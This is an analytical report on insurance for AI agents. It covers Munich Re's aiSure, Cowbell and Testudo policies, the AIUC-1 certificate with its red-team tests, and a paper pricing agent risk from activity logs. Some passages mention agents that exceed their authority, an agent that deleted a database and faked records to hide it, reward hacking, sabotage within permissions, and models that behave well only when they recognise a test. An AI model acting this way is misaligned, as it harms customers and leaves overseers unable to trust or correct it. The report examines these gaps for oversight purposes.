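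The oldest affirmative policy is aiSure, from the German reinsurer Munich Re, which has sold this kind of cover since 2018. A presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describes two versions. In one, the seller of an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and the insurer reimburses the seller for any penalties it has to pay. In the other, a company that uses AI insures itself against specified kinds of underperformance.

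Munich Re now also sells the cover to developers and vendors through Mosaic Insurance, with an initial limit of 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told the Bermuda newspaper The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the target separately for each risk, according to the model and the vendor's guarantee.

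Suppose a vendor promises that its fraud detector will misjudge no more than 5% of transactions in any month (the figures are invented). If the rate reaches 6%, the vendor owes its customer a penalty and the insurer covers it. Reinsurance News explains that nobody has to prove negligence and that measured performance settles the claim quickly. If two detectors both average 3.5%, but one varies between 3% and 4% and the other between 1% and 6%, the insurer should charge more for the second because it sometimes exceeds the 5% limit.

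A further difficulty is that a model's error rate can change after the insurer has measured it. The actuarial presentation sets this out with the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. For example, the fraud detector might start receiving transactions from a country that was rare in its training data. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), changes. For example, fraudsters may have learned to imitate honest customers, so the kinds of transactions that used to be harmless are now often fraudulent. In either case, the test results used to set the premium no longer show how well the model performs.

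Policies that pay when an AI misses a performance target don't cover every loss. AgentInsured, an anonymous website and so a weak source, lists as gaps losses too small to reach the threshold, losses that nobody measures, and regulators' penalties. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to a vendor's ordinary cyber and technology policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. A coding agent that met its accuracy target all year could therefore delete a customer's database without triggering the performance policy.

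Armilla, the Lloyd's-backed managing general agent, assesses AI systems itself before it insures them. Testudo also sells through Lloyd's but targets a different market: companies that build other firms' generative AI into their work, such as a retailer with a bought-in customer service chatbot. According to plans it announced before its launch, Testudo would cover third-party claims for financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement, injury, property damage and leaked data. This would replace the cover that the ISO clauses remove and add financial loss. Testudo would not insure developers or vendors that customise models, and it promised not to subject clients to invasive audits.

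Beazley and CFC, two established London insurers, have added AI to existing products. In September 2026, CFC added affirmative AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Such a policy would cover a dispute over copyright or patents, but not an agent sending money to the wrong supplier. According to AgentInsured, Beazley's cyber policies cap AI losses at about 10% of the total limit, so a $10 million policy would pay at most about $1 million for them. This figure needs checking against an actual policy.

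Cowbell's new policy is the most clearly designed for AI agents. Small and medium-sized American businesses can buy it from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data, discriminates, gives inaccurate or unsafe output, is manipulated by an attacker, or escapes established controls. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy may cover costs such as investigating the incident, money that the business cannot recover, and usage charges that an agent runs up in a loop. Unlike Testudo's planned cover, it pays for the insured business's own losses as well as claims by other people.

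In one of Cowbell's scenarios, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders, and a supplier then goes into liquidation while holding the money. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns using outdated rates. Some of the triggers, such as exceeding authority and escaping controls, would also describe a severe failure, but the scenarios are all routine.

| Policy | Buyer | What makes it pay | Limit | Check before cover |
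|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | AI developers and vendors | The model misses an agreed accuracy target | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) | Assessment of the model |
| Armilla | Organisations exposed to AI errors | AI invents facts or underperforms | $25 million or more, according to AgentInsured | Technical assessment |
| Testudo | Companies using other firms' generative AI | An outsider's claim over the AI's output | $9.25 million, according to AgentInsured | No invasive audit |
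| Cowbell | Small and medium-sized US businesses using agents | An "AI Incident" | None given at launch | Review of monitoring, autonomy and governance |

Cowbell has a separate cyber policy for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion. It includes affirmative AI cover and has a limit of up to $10 million, as SC Media's *Cowbell Cyber launches new insurance for advanced digital risks* reports.

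### Do exclusions create demand or leave a gap?

Optimists can point to cyber insurance. About twenty years ago, Lyons recalls, insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies without ever having priced that risk. They excluded those losses, and a large market in separate cyber policies followed. Something similar may be starting with AI. Testudo designed its product with the ISO exclusions in mind. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a startup called Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

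But these launches show only that sellers expect demand, and there is little sign yet of many buyers. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes affirmative AI policies as at an early stage and not widely adopted. An "admitted" policy comes from an insurer licensed by the state, which also reviews the policy's wording. As of August 2026, no admitted policy replaced the coverage that the generative AI exclusions removed. Cowbell's policy is also non-admitted, and *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) notes that only wholesale brokers will sell it.

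An exclusion increases the travel company's incentive to prevent mistakes. The company expects ten mistakes a year at $5,000 each, and a filter would halve them. Under silent cover with a $1,000 deductible, the filter saves the company only $5,000 a year, because the insurer pays the rest and doesn't adjust the premium. Under an exclusion, the company bears every loss itself, so the filter saves it $25,000. Under the affirmative policy described earlier, with a premium that responds fully to the filter, the company saves $30,000.

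By this arithmetic, the exclusion provides most of the incentive for prevention even if nobody sells replacement cover, because an uninsured company keeps whatever it saves by avoiding losses. Priced cover adds only $5,000, which is the insurer's margin on the claims avoided.

This depends on the company knowing that it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), thinks that most don't. A company that doesn't know still values the filter at $5,000 and then has to pay for all ten mistakes. Kenneally's new business sells insurers the evidence to price AI risk, so she benefits if people worry about the gap, but her claim is plausible. Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow cover by revising definitions or application questions, without adding a recognisable AI exclusion. John Doyle, chief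 executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

Exclusions also do little to prevent losses that exceed a company's assets, since the company has little financial reason to prevent those anyway. An insurer with a $50 million policy at stake would have a much stronger reason. None of the affirmative policies with a known limit comes close to $50 million, except possibly Armilla's, and insurers seem to be withdrawing first from the excess policies that could reach that amount.

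Competition may slow the spread of these exclusions. McMullin expects some insurers to avoid them, because excluding AI makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses it, and others to cover the risk for an extra premium.

### Which policies charge less for a safer agent

Among the policies not tied to the AIUC-1 certificate, aiSure has the clearest evidence that premiums depend on a model's quality. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium, and that the insurer's assessment begins with how the client developed the model. This is Munich Re's own account of its pricing rather than a set of published rates, but it is much more direct than anything the other insurers have said. Munich Re also has a commercial reason to price this way, because it pays whenever a model falls short.

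Cowbell assesses a business on three factors: how well the business can observe its agents, how much authority they have, and how it governs them. Cowbell has not said that a good score lowers the premium. Even if it does, the business would earn the saving through better logs, tighter permissions and more human approvals. These measures are sensible, but spending on them wouldn't pay a developer to make its model more honest.

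Armilla could use its technical assessment to charge different prices for different systems, but there is no public evidence of how far it does so. Testudo promises to avoid invasive audits, so it would learn little about an agent and would find it hard to reward a safer one. There is no public evidence that Beazley or CFC offers a discount for safety on its additions. Researchers at the Edinburgh Futures Institute have recommended that safer AI systems cost less to insure, with premiums that rise and fall with a system's record.

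The discount on Munich Re's aiSure goes to developers and vendors, who can improve the model itself, and it might well help fund research on accuracy and on models that cope with unfamiliar data. Munich Re regards AI insurance as suited to routine failures, which are frequent and low in severity. It measures quality by how often a model gets a defined task wrong, so a model that concealed its aims but did the task well would qualify for the lower premium.

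## The AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance attached to it

AIUC's product for AI agents is broader than Munich Re's aiSure. The company tests an agent against its AIUC-1 standard, issues a certificate if the agent passes, and arranges insurance at a price that is supposed to depend on the results.

### The company and its income

Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani launched AIUC in July 2025. Kvist joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and sales employee. Dattani led insurance work at McKinsey and was then chief operating officer of METR. Goldman names a third founder, Brandon Wang, who had previously started a consumer underwriting business.

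Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the $15 million seed round. At GitHub he had sold the coding assistant Copilot to companies that worried about its legal risks, and he had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. In September 2026, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that the company had raised $40 million, citing a Latent Space interview with Kvist. This second-hand figure deserves some caution, and Neely, an adviser in Sydney, does not explain whether it includes the original $15 million.

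AIUC earns money from certification and from insurance. Why You Should Join, an enthusiastic newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, reports that the insurer collects the premium and pays AIUC a commission on it. AIUC may also get a **contingent commission**, a bonus that depends on keeping claims low relative to premiums and selling enough policies.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) similarly describes AIUC as a managing general agent, not a licensed insurer, and names Beazley as one of the insurers backing it. The insurer pays the claims, so AIUC itself risks only its commission. Mindgard sells testing tools to companies that want the certificate, so it has no obvious reason to disparage AIUC.

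AIUC-1 certification has no list price. For comparison, the newsletter Why You Should Join puts the cost of a SOC 2 audit, a common check on a software company's security, at $20,000 to $60,000. AIUC-1 also requires repeated attacks on the agent, so it may well cost more. The newsletter reports that Ada, which sells customer-service agents, used its certificate to unblock a deployment with one of the world's largest social media platforms, but it doesn't give the contract's value.

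### How an agent gets certified

The vendor and AIUC first agree on the scope, meaning which agent to assess, what it can do and what data it can reach. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, suggests that a company with several agents start with the riskiest. AIUC's staff then help the vendor find gaps and set up the technical environment.

According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, an accredited outside auditor assesses the vendor's controls and AIUC runs the technical tests itself. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must examine production code, configuration and logs. The standards organisation BSI also offers the audit of operational controls.

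Schellman expects most companies to finish the certification process in four to eight weeks, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives a range of four to ten. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

Why You Should Join illustrates the process with an imaginary customer-service agent that can issue refunds and read past conversations. A tester talks it into a full refund that the company's policy forbids, and then gets it to reveal a customer's personal data. The vendor makes the refund tool check the policy first, refers large refunds to a person, and removes personal data from the stored conversations. AIUC repeats the failed tests until the agent passes. The repairs all use known methods, as expected for a process that takes a couple of months.

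Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or grace periods when a certified agent fails a later test, and it advises vendors to ask their auditor.

### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. Mindgard cautions that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios includes many versions of the same attack. In a **prompt injection**, for example, an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions, perhaps hidden in a web page or document it reads. Translating the same instructions into another language makes another scenario.

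Suppose, generously, that the tests were a random sample of ordinary use and that an agent passed every one. A statistical rule of thumb then puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of tests:

3 ÷ 5,835 ≈ 0.05%

or about one failure in 1,945 conversations. The travel company's agent in the earlier example made a costly mistake only once in 100,000 conversations, which still added up to $50,000 a year. The chance that 5,835 random tests would catch even one such mistake is

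1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^5,835 ≈ 5.7%

Real tests should do much better than this, because the testers try to make the agent fail instead of waiting for it to fail by chance. This helps only with failures they know how to provoke. Passing many tests is weak evidence that the agent is free of failures that nobody has thought of or that appear only outside tests.

### The six domains

The AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains. For each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor should have and others that it may add.

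AIUC-1 has eight requirements on data and privacy. A vendor must tell customers how it uses their data (A001) and limit an agent's access to what its task needs (A003). It also needs safeguards against leaks of personal data (A006) and against one customer's data reaching another (A005).

Security has ten requirements. The most demanding is probably B001, which requires outside testers to attack the agent at least quarterly with prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). B006 requires technical limits that stop an agent from acting beyond its authority.

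The 12 safety requirements concern what an agent tells people. The vendor lists the risks its agent poses (C001) and tests for them before deployment (C002). Outside testers then check every quarter for harmful answers (C010), answers on subjects the agent should avoid (C011), and any other outputs marked as high-risk on the vendor's list (C012).

Reliability has only four requirements, but they cover the failures most familiar from lawsuits and insurance claims. D001 and D002 deal with invented facts, and D003 and D004 deal with **tool calls**, the commands an agent gives to use other software.

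The accountability domain has 15 requirements, mostly for documentation. For example, a vendor needs a written plan for what to do if a made-up answer from the agent costs a customer a lot of money (E003), a named person to approve important changes (E004) and logs of the agent's activity (E015). The last domain, society, has two requirements, F001 on cyberattacks and F002 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

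AIUC's consultation response gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. To pass, the vendor submits the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The report records the criteria for passing, the findings, any repairs and the results of a second test. Human approval of sensitive actions counts as a supplemental control, so a vendor can pass without it.

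The published requirements don't set a maximum failure rate. D002, for instance, requires a qualified outside tester, quarterly tests for invented facts, and records of the results and repairs. An agent that invents facts in 2% of its answers and one that does so in 0.2% could both comply with that wording. AIUC can still be stricter in its own testing, and an insurer could charge the two vendors different premiums. But a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell the two agents apart.

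Some safeguards that matter for more capable agents are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs (C007) and ways to pause, stop or redirect an agent (C009). However, the mandatory failure plans may include a way to freeze the system. AIUC gave stricter advice to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. AIUC recommended that a financial institution's staff be able to pause an agent or revoke its access, and that this ability be tested.

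### Revisions in 2026

AIUC revises the standard each January, April, July and October. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents, which were spreading quickly. It also merged two requirements on record-keeping and transparency into others.

The second-quarter changes dealt with agents' permissions and connections. Mindgard describes new controls for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link agents to outside tools and data, and clearer rules on agents' identities. Under the current text, vendors must authenticate whoever calls an agent's interfaces (B008). They may also give each agent its own verifiable identity and watch for changes to a connected tool's description after approval.

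Coding agents feature prominently in the July release. B010 requires vendors to have safeguards that steer an agent towards secure code, such as checking that a software package it recommends exists. A008 covers passwords and access keys that an agent might leak or write into a program.

All these revisions followed products that vendors were already selling and attacks that security staff already feared, as one might expect given who advises AIUC. When Schellman became the first auditor, it described a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders, and Sensiba later counted more than 250. These leaders are accountable for data leaks and break-ins at their companies, and few have had to deal with a model that conceals its aims.

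The quarterly schedule could still help safety research. If researchers developed a reliable test for sabotage, AIUC could add it within months, and every certified vendor would have to pay for it. Researchers could therefore expect a market for the test sooner than under a standard that changes every few years.

### Severe failures

The table compares the failures in question with the July text.

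| Failure | Requirements | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | D001, D002 | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests |
| Unauthorised tool calls | D003, D004 | Limits, logs and quarterly outside tests |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | B001 | Quarterly outside attacks |
| False or misleading statements to users | C003, C010 | Filters and quarterly outside tests |
| Help with cyberattacks | F001 | The model developer's own test results |
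| Help with weapons of mass destruction | F002 | The model developer's own test results |
| Reward hacking, sabotage, behaviour that changes under test | None by name | None |

For F001 and F002, the only control AIUC-1 says a vendor should have is test results from the company that trained the model. Other controls, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are optional. In an interview with Goldman, Kvist argued for independent testing by pointing out that Toyota doesn't run the car industry's crash tests. Yet for catastrophic misuse, AIUC-1 relies on the developer's own tests. There is a practical case for this, since the developer knows the model best and few vendors could test for weapons knowledge safely. But the vendor only has to collect a document that the developer has probably already written, so F002 adds almost no money for research on misuse.

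The July text mentions deception only as a type of harmful output, in the same list as angry replies, bias and offensive content. A tester can check whether a sales agent lies to a customer about a product much more easily than whether an agent lies to its own operator about what it has done. In the Replit case, a test of tool calls might have caught the deletion of the database, but no requirement specifically covers the fake records that hid it.

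Reward hacking and sabotage are even less likely to show up. A coding agent that games its own tests could satisfy B010, which concerns the security of the code, not whether the agent did the job. B006 blocks actions beyond an agent's authority, but an agent could do serious damage within that authority, for example by adding a subtle error to a file it has permission to edit.

The standard also does not address models that behave well because they recognise a test. Such an agent could pass the tests every quarter. The logs required by E015 might expose it if somebody compared its conduct in tests with its conduct at work, but the standard does not require that comparison. Complete records of an agent's steps, and logs that nobody can secretly alter, are optional.

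AIUC also advised the Financial Stability Board not to treat a model's written reasoning as reliable evidence of how it reached a decision, because the displayed steps may not be the real ones. It prefers records of what the agent read, which tools it used and what happened. Those records are a sensible choice for an auditor reconstructing a mistaken payment, but they often do not show whether an error was honest or deliberate. Telling the two apart reliably is among the research problems that most need funding.

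Customers could use the standard to require more testing. If a bank insisted that a vendor add sabotage to its risk list, C012 might require outside tests for it every quarter. Vendors could also put pressure on model developers through E006, which requires vendors to assess the companies whose models they use. AIUC suggests assessing data handling, personal information, security, legal compliance and whether the model is open source, but not whether the developer has tested the model for hidden aims. Adding that criterion would give developers a commercial reason to run such tests, at little cost to vendors.

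### The policies for ElevenLabs and Lovable

In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with insurance based on the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of ElevenLabs' voice agents when its customers deploy them.

TBPN Digest (2026) describes the insurance as covering hallucinations and data leaks. The digest is carelessly written and misspells the name of AIUC's lead investor, but its description fits AIUC's usual offer. Why You Should Join lists cover for invented answers, leaked data, copyright disputes, defamatory or harmful output, and mistaken actions such as wrong refunds. In its example, an update to a refund tool causes an agent to wrongly pay out several thousand dollars. The vendor pays its share of the loss, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit.

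AIUC advertised policies covering up to $50 million, backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That is well above the limits of most other AI policies, but ElevenLabs may have bought less than the maximum. Its insurer may also not be Beazley, even though Beazley is a partner of AIUC.

Lovable, whose coding agent builds software from plain-language descriptions, followed with an AIUC-1-backed policy in August 2026. A coding agent could be harder to insure than a voice agent because it could put the same insecure pattern in thousands of customers' programs. The losses might not appear until an attacker found the flaw, perhaps long after the policy had ended.

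These policies show that vendors will buy cover tied to a safety certificate. They are weaker evidence that vendors of safer agents pay less. Goldman reported at the launch that prices would reflect how safe a system was, and Kvist suggested that agents that passed the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. Why You Should Join expects safer systems to get higher limits or to bear a smaller share of each loss. These are plans and descriptions, and evidence of a real discount would be two similar agents where the one with better test results had the lower premium.

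The losses AIUC's policies cover closely match the failures it tests for directly. This is good design for an insurer, which wants to measure what it will have to pay for. It also means that AIUC will learn mostly about routine failures from claims, since these are the losses vendors are likely to report.

### Objections to the certificate

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sets out the main criticisms in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. One is that the standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor can therefore decide what counts as an agent and which of its agents to certify, with which tools and data. If a vendor certified an agent that could refund at most $100, and a customer then raised the cap to $10,000, the certificate would provide little information about the agent in use.

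AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but defining the word would not solve the problem of scope. AIUC accepts much of the criticism. It told the board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has configured an agent properly, and that each bank should check its own deployment. A narrow scope also has advantages. Fieldguide, which makes agents for auditors, had its product certified for audit and advisory work, so the tests used documents and tasks from that work. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

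Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and promises of a fast and easy audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside organisation accredits the bodies that issue ISO 42001, an international certificate for managing AI. The risk of leniency is smaller for the technical tests, because AIUC runs them and the vendor can't choose the tester. A lenient auditor could still accept scant documentation, and documentation is most of the evidence for F002.

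The most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC earns more when more vendors pass, and a demanding standard might discourage vendors from applying.

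AIUC disclosed a commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". But its founders reject the comparison with rating agencies. They argue that rating agencies did not have to pay when bonds failed, whereas AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

### Would a bad certificate cost AIUC money?

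AIUC earns a commission and does not pay the claims. The reply would be convincing if it did pay them. As things stand, the strength of the reply depends on how much commission AIUC could lose by issuing a bad certificate.

Suppose AIUC has arranged policies for 100 vendors, who each pay a premium of $100,000 (all figures are invented). The insurer pays AIUC a 20% commission on the $10 million total, or $2 million, plus a $500,000 bonus if claims stay below $5 million. Another vendor then applies, with an agent that has a 5% chance of causing a $20 million loss within the year. AIUC would earn a $50,000 fee and $20,000 in commission from certifying and insuring the agent.

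AIUC's gain: $50,000 + $20,000 = $70,000

AIUC's expected loss of bonus: 5% × $500,000 = $25,000

The insurer's expected claims: 5% × $20 million = $1 million

On these figures, AIUC gains $45,000 by approving the agent, while the insurer takes on $1 million of expected claims for a $100,000 premium. AIUC also loses the same $500,000 bonus whether the claim is for $10 million or $50 million, so it has no extra financial reason to guard against the larger claim.

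This leaves out the insurer's response. After a $20 million claim on an agent that should never have passed, the insurer might stop working with AIUC. Losing a year's ordinary commission would cost AIUC $2 million, so a 5% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $100,000. Including the bonus, the total expected cost is $125,000, more than the $70,000 gain. The founders' reply therefore has some force, if the insurer can tell a bad certificate from bad luck and is willing to leave.

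The insurance gives AIUC less financial reason to guard against failures that take years to appear, because AIUC collects fees and commissions in the meantime. It gives AIUC hardly any such reason when a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance. Mindgard says that a company may buy the policy after certification. If an uninsured agent causes a loss, AIUC's insurer receives no claim and AIUC loses no commission, although a well-publicised failure could still hurt the certificate's reputation.

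The reply would be much stronger if AIUC had to pay 10% of every claim. The risky agent in the example would then cost it another $100,000 in expected losses, enough to make approval unprofitable even if the insurer never threatened to leave. AIUC's payment would also grow with the size of the loss, up to the policy's limit. Harbor, the rival startup, says it will put its own money behind the risk that remains after its monitoring, according to Insurance Business. An insurer that relies on AIUC's tests could insist on a similar arrangement, or pay independent testers to repeat some of the tests.

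## An experiment in pricing agent failures from activity logs

An insurer can reward a vendor for making an agent safer only if it can estimate how much less it will pay in claims. In most kinds of insurance, that estimate comes from past claims. AI agents have produced few claims so far, and the agents that caused them may no longer be in use.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

The length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and the customer will probably have given the agent new tools and duties before renewal. Claims from three years ago would involve agents that businesses trusted with much smaller jobs.

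Claims data are also late and incomplete, because many lawsuits settle privately, others take years, and public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost. Industry averages hide large differences between systems. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates if one has better filters and narrower permissions.

Some failures never become claims because nobody notices them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in coding, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A customer may discover such a failure months later, or blame it on something other than the agent.

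### Test scores, safeguards and usage

Trout and colleagues would use data about the agent as it is now in their premium formula. They would use performance evaluations to estimate the probability of a failure, red teaming to estimate how bad it could get, and similar losses that didn't involve AI to estimate what it might cost. The insurer would then adjust the price for the agent's safeguards and multiply it by actual usage, such as the number of requests to the model, instead of relying on the customer's revenue.

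Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 3 of 10,000 simulated conversations, at an average cost of $400 (the figures are invented). A customer with 20,000 conversations a year can expect to lose $2,400, while one with 2 million can expect to lose $240,000. If the two have equal revenue, an insurer that prices by revenue would charge them the same premium. A filter that halves the mistakes would cut expected annual losses by $1,200 for the light user and $120,000 for the heavy one, so pricing by usage gives customers with larger expected losses a stronger incentive to reduce mistakes.

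Model developers and cloud companies already hold much of this information. They can see which tools an agent calls, whether a customer has switched off the content filters, and whether an agent sold for customer support has started giving financial advice. Trout and colleagues want insurers to arrange access to this information, much as car insurers collect driving data.

The choice of test score matters, because an average success rate leaves out a lot. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their measures is outcome consistency, which for a single task is

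(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. Imagine two agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, so s is either 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. An insurer could exclude the 20 tasks that defeat the consistent agent, but has no such option with the other one.

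Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

Tests such as AIUC-1's quarterly ones could supply some of these scores but may miss new kinds of failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one working agent system. The system's thousands of tests and other checks stopped 87% of incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones. This is only one system, but the pattern is what one would expect.

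### Scoring an agent's log

Xu and colleagues, in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to price insurance for AI agents from logs of what the agents do. They insure an **episode**, which consists of a customer, a task and the log of the agent's actions. The same action can cause much larger losses for one customer than for another. In their model, a customer who uses an agent only to look things up has an average of $2,000 at stake, while one who uses it to run financial operations has an average of $250,000.

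Software sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money, and rates it on five dimensions.

| Symbol | Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| α | Irreversibility | How hard the action is to undo, from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion |
| β | Blast radius | How many files, records or people it could affect |
| γ | Uncertainty | Whether the agent would choose the same action if it tried again |
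| δ | Timing | Whether there is still time to catch an error |
| ε | Attribution | How clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent |

The score for one action is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1 and depend on the field of work. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. α multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

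In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes a date-reading program and then overwrites records in a live database without a trial run. The overwriting scores

r = 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) ≈ 0.62

Of the run's other nine actions, only an edit to the program scores above zero, at 0.081. The risk of the whole run, R, combines the average score with the average of the worst fifth of the actions, and a second formula turns R into p, the estimated probability of a loss:

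R = 0.6 × average + 0.4 × worst-fifth average

p = σ(6R − 3)

Xu and colleagues get R = 0.29 and p = 22% by using only the worst action, but the worst fifth of ten actions is two actions. Averaging the worst two gives p of about 13%. That is below their alarm's 15% threshold, so the alarm would not stop the agent before it touched the database. The values 6 and −3 are default settings that nobody has fitted to insurance claims.

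The example has $29,200 at stake, so a 22% chance of loss makes the expected loss $6,453. If the customer had a reliable way to undo the change, and this cut α from 0.90 to 0.20, the paper's arithmetic would put the chance of loss, p, at about 7% and the expected loss at about $2,040. The obvious way to get a lower price is therefore to buy backups and trial runs, which are well worth having but involve no new research.

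### From a score to a premium

An insurer does not pay the whole of every loss. Its expected claim for an episode is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- **L** is the expected claim.
- **p** is the probability that the episode causes a loss.
- **v** is verifiability, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the claim when the log cannot show that the agent caused the loss.
- **ρ** is the share of the loss that the customer agrees to keep.
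- **S** is the size of the loss, **D** is the deductible and **C** is the policy's limit.
- **E** means the average over all the possible sizes of loss.

Take p = 0.01, v = 0.8, ρ = 0.1, a loss of $200,000, a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $100,000. The loss minus the deductible is $190,000, which the limit reduces to $100,000:

L = 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $720

A loss of $2 million would give the same $720, so above the limit a worse failure does not raise the price.

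The premium must also pay for the capital that an insurer holds against very bad outcomes. Xu and colleagues measure these with **CVaR95**, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If the five most expensive runs out of 100 cost $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $100,000, then CVaR95 is $40,000. Their premium is

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + λ × CVaR95 + $50

where λ sets the charge for bad outcomes and the $50 covers administration. For the database example, with λ at 0.3 and CVaR95 at about $18,300, the premium is $12,324, almost twice the expected loss.

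### What the experiment measured

For their main result, Xu and colleagues generated a synthetic portfolio of five sets of 5,000 episodes, with four kinds of customer and four kinds of task. They compared a flat price for each product with a price based on the log. The flat price missed the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, and the log-based price by $569.

The improvement is so large partly because the researchers gave each episode a hidden probability of failure and generated its log from that probability plus a little random noise, so the log was bound to reveal that probability. The comparison also favours the log because a flat price has to be set before the work starts, whereas the full log exists only afterwards. A real insurer should expect a much smaller gain.

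Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 logs of real coding agents from a public collection called SWE-smith. They set the price using three of the customer types and tested it on the fourth. For financial customers, the hardest case, the average error fell from $6,080 to $1,890, though that group had only 41 logs. The agents' actions were real, but the dollar losses came from the researchers' rules. The log-based price used some of the same inputs as those rules, which explains some of the agreement.

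Experts reviewed 300 of these logs and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. They saw each suggestion before judging it, which tends to raise agreement. They rated the rationale for a loss a clear yes in only 53.7% of cases and partial in the rest.

The experiment also simulated a control meant to prevent losses, which pauses the agent for review whenever the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review (put at $20 to $220). On the 1,000 coding logs, this cut CVaR95 by 72%, to $3,069, while reviewing 18.8% of the runs. A simpler rule, to review every deletion, database change and financial action, covered more runs (25.7%) but left CVaR95 higher, at $5,018. This is decent evidence that an insurer could target reviews better than a fixed list of actions does. The evidence for the 72% reduction is weaker, because no agents were paused and the figure depends on an assumption about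 how much of each loss a review would prevent.

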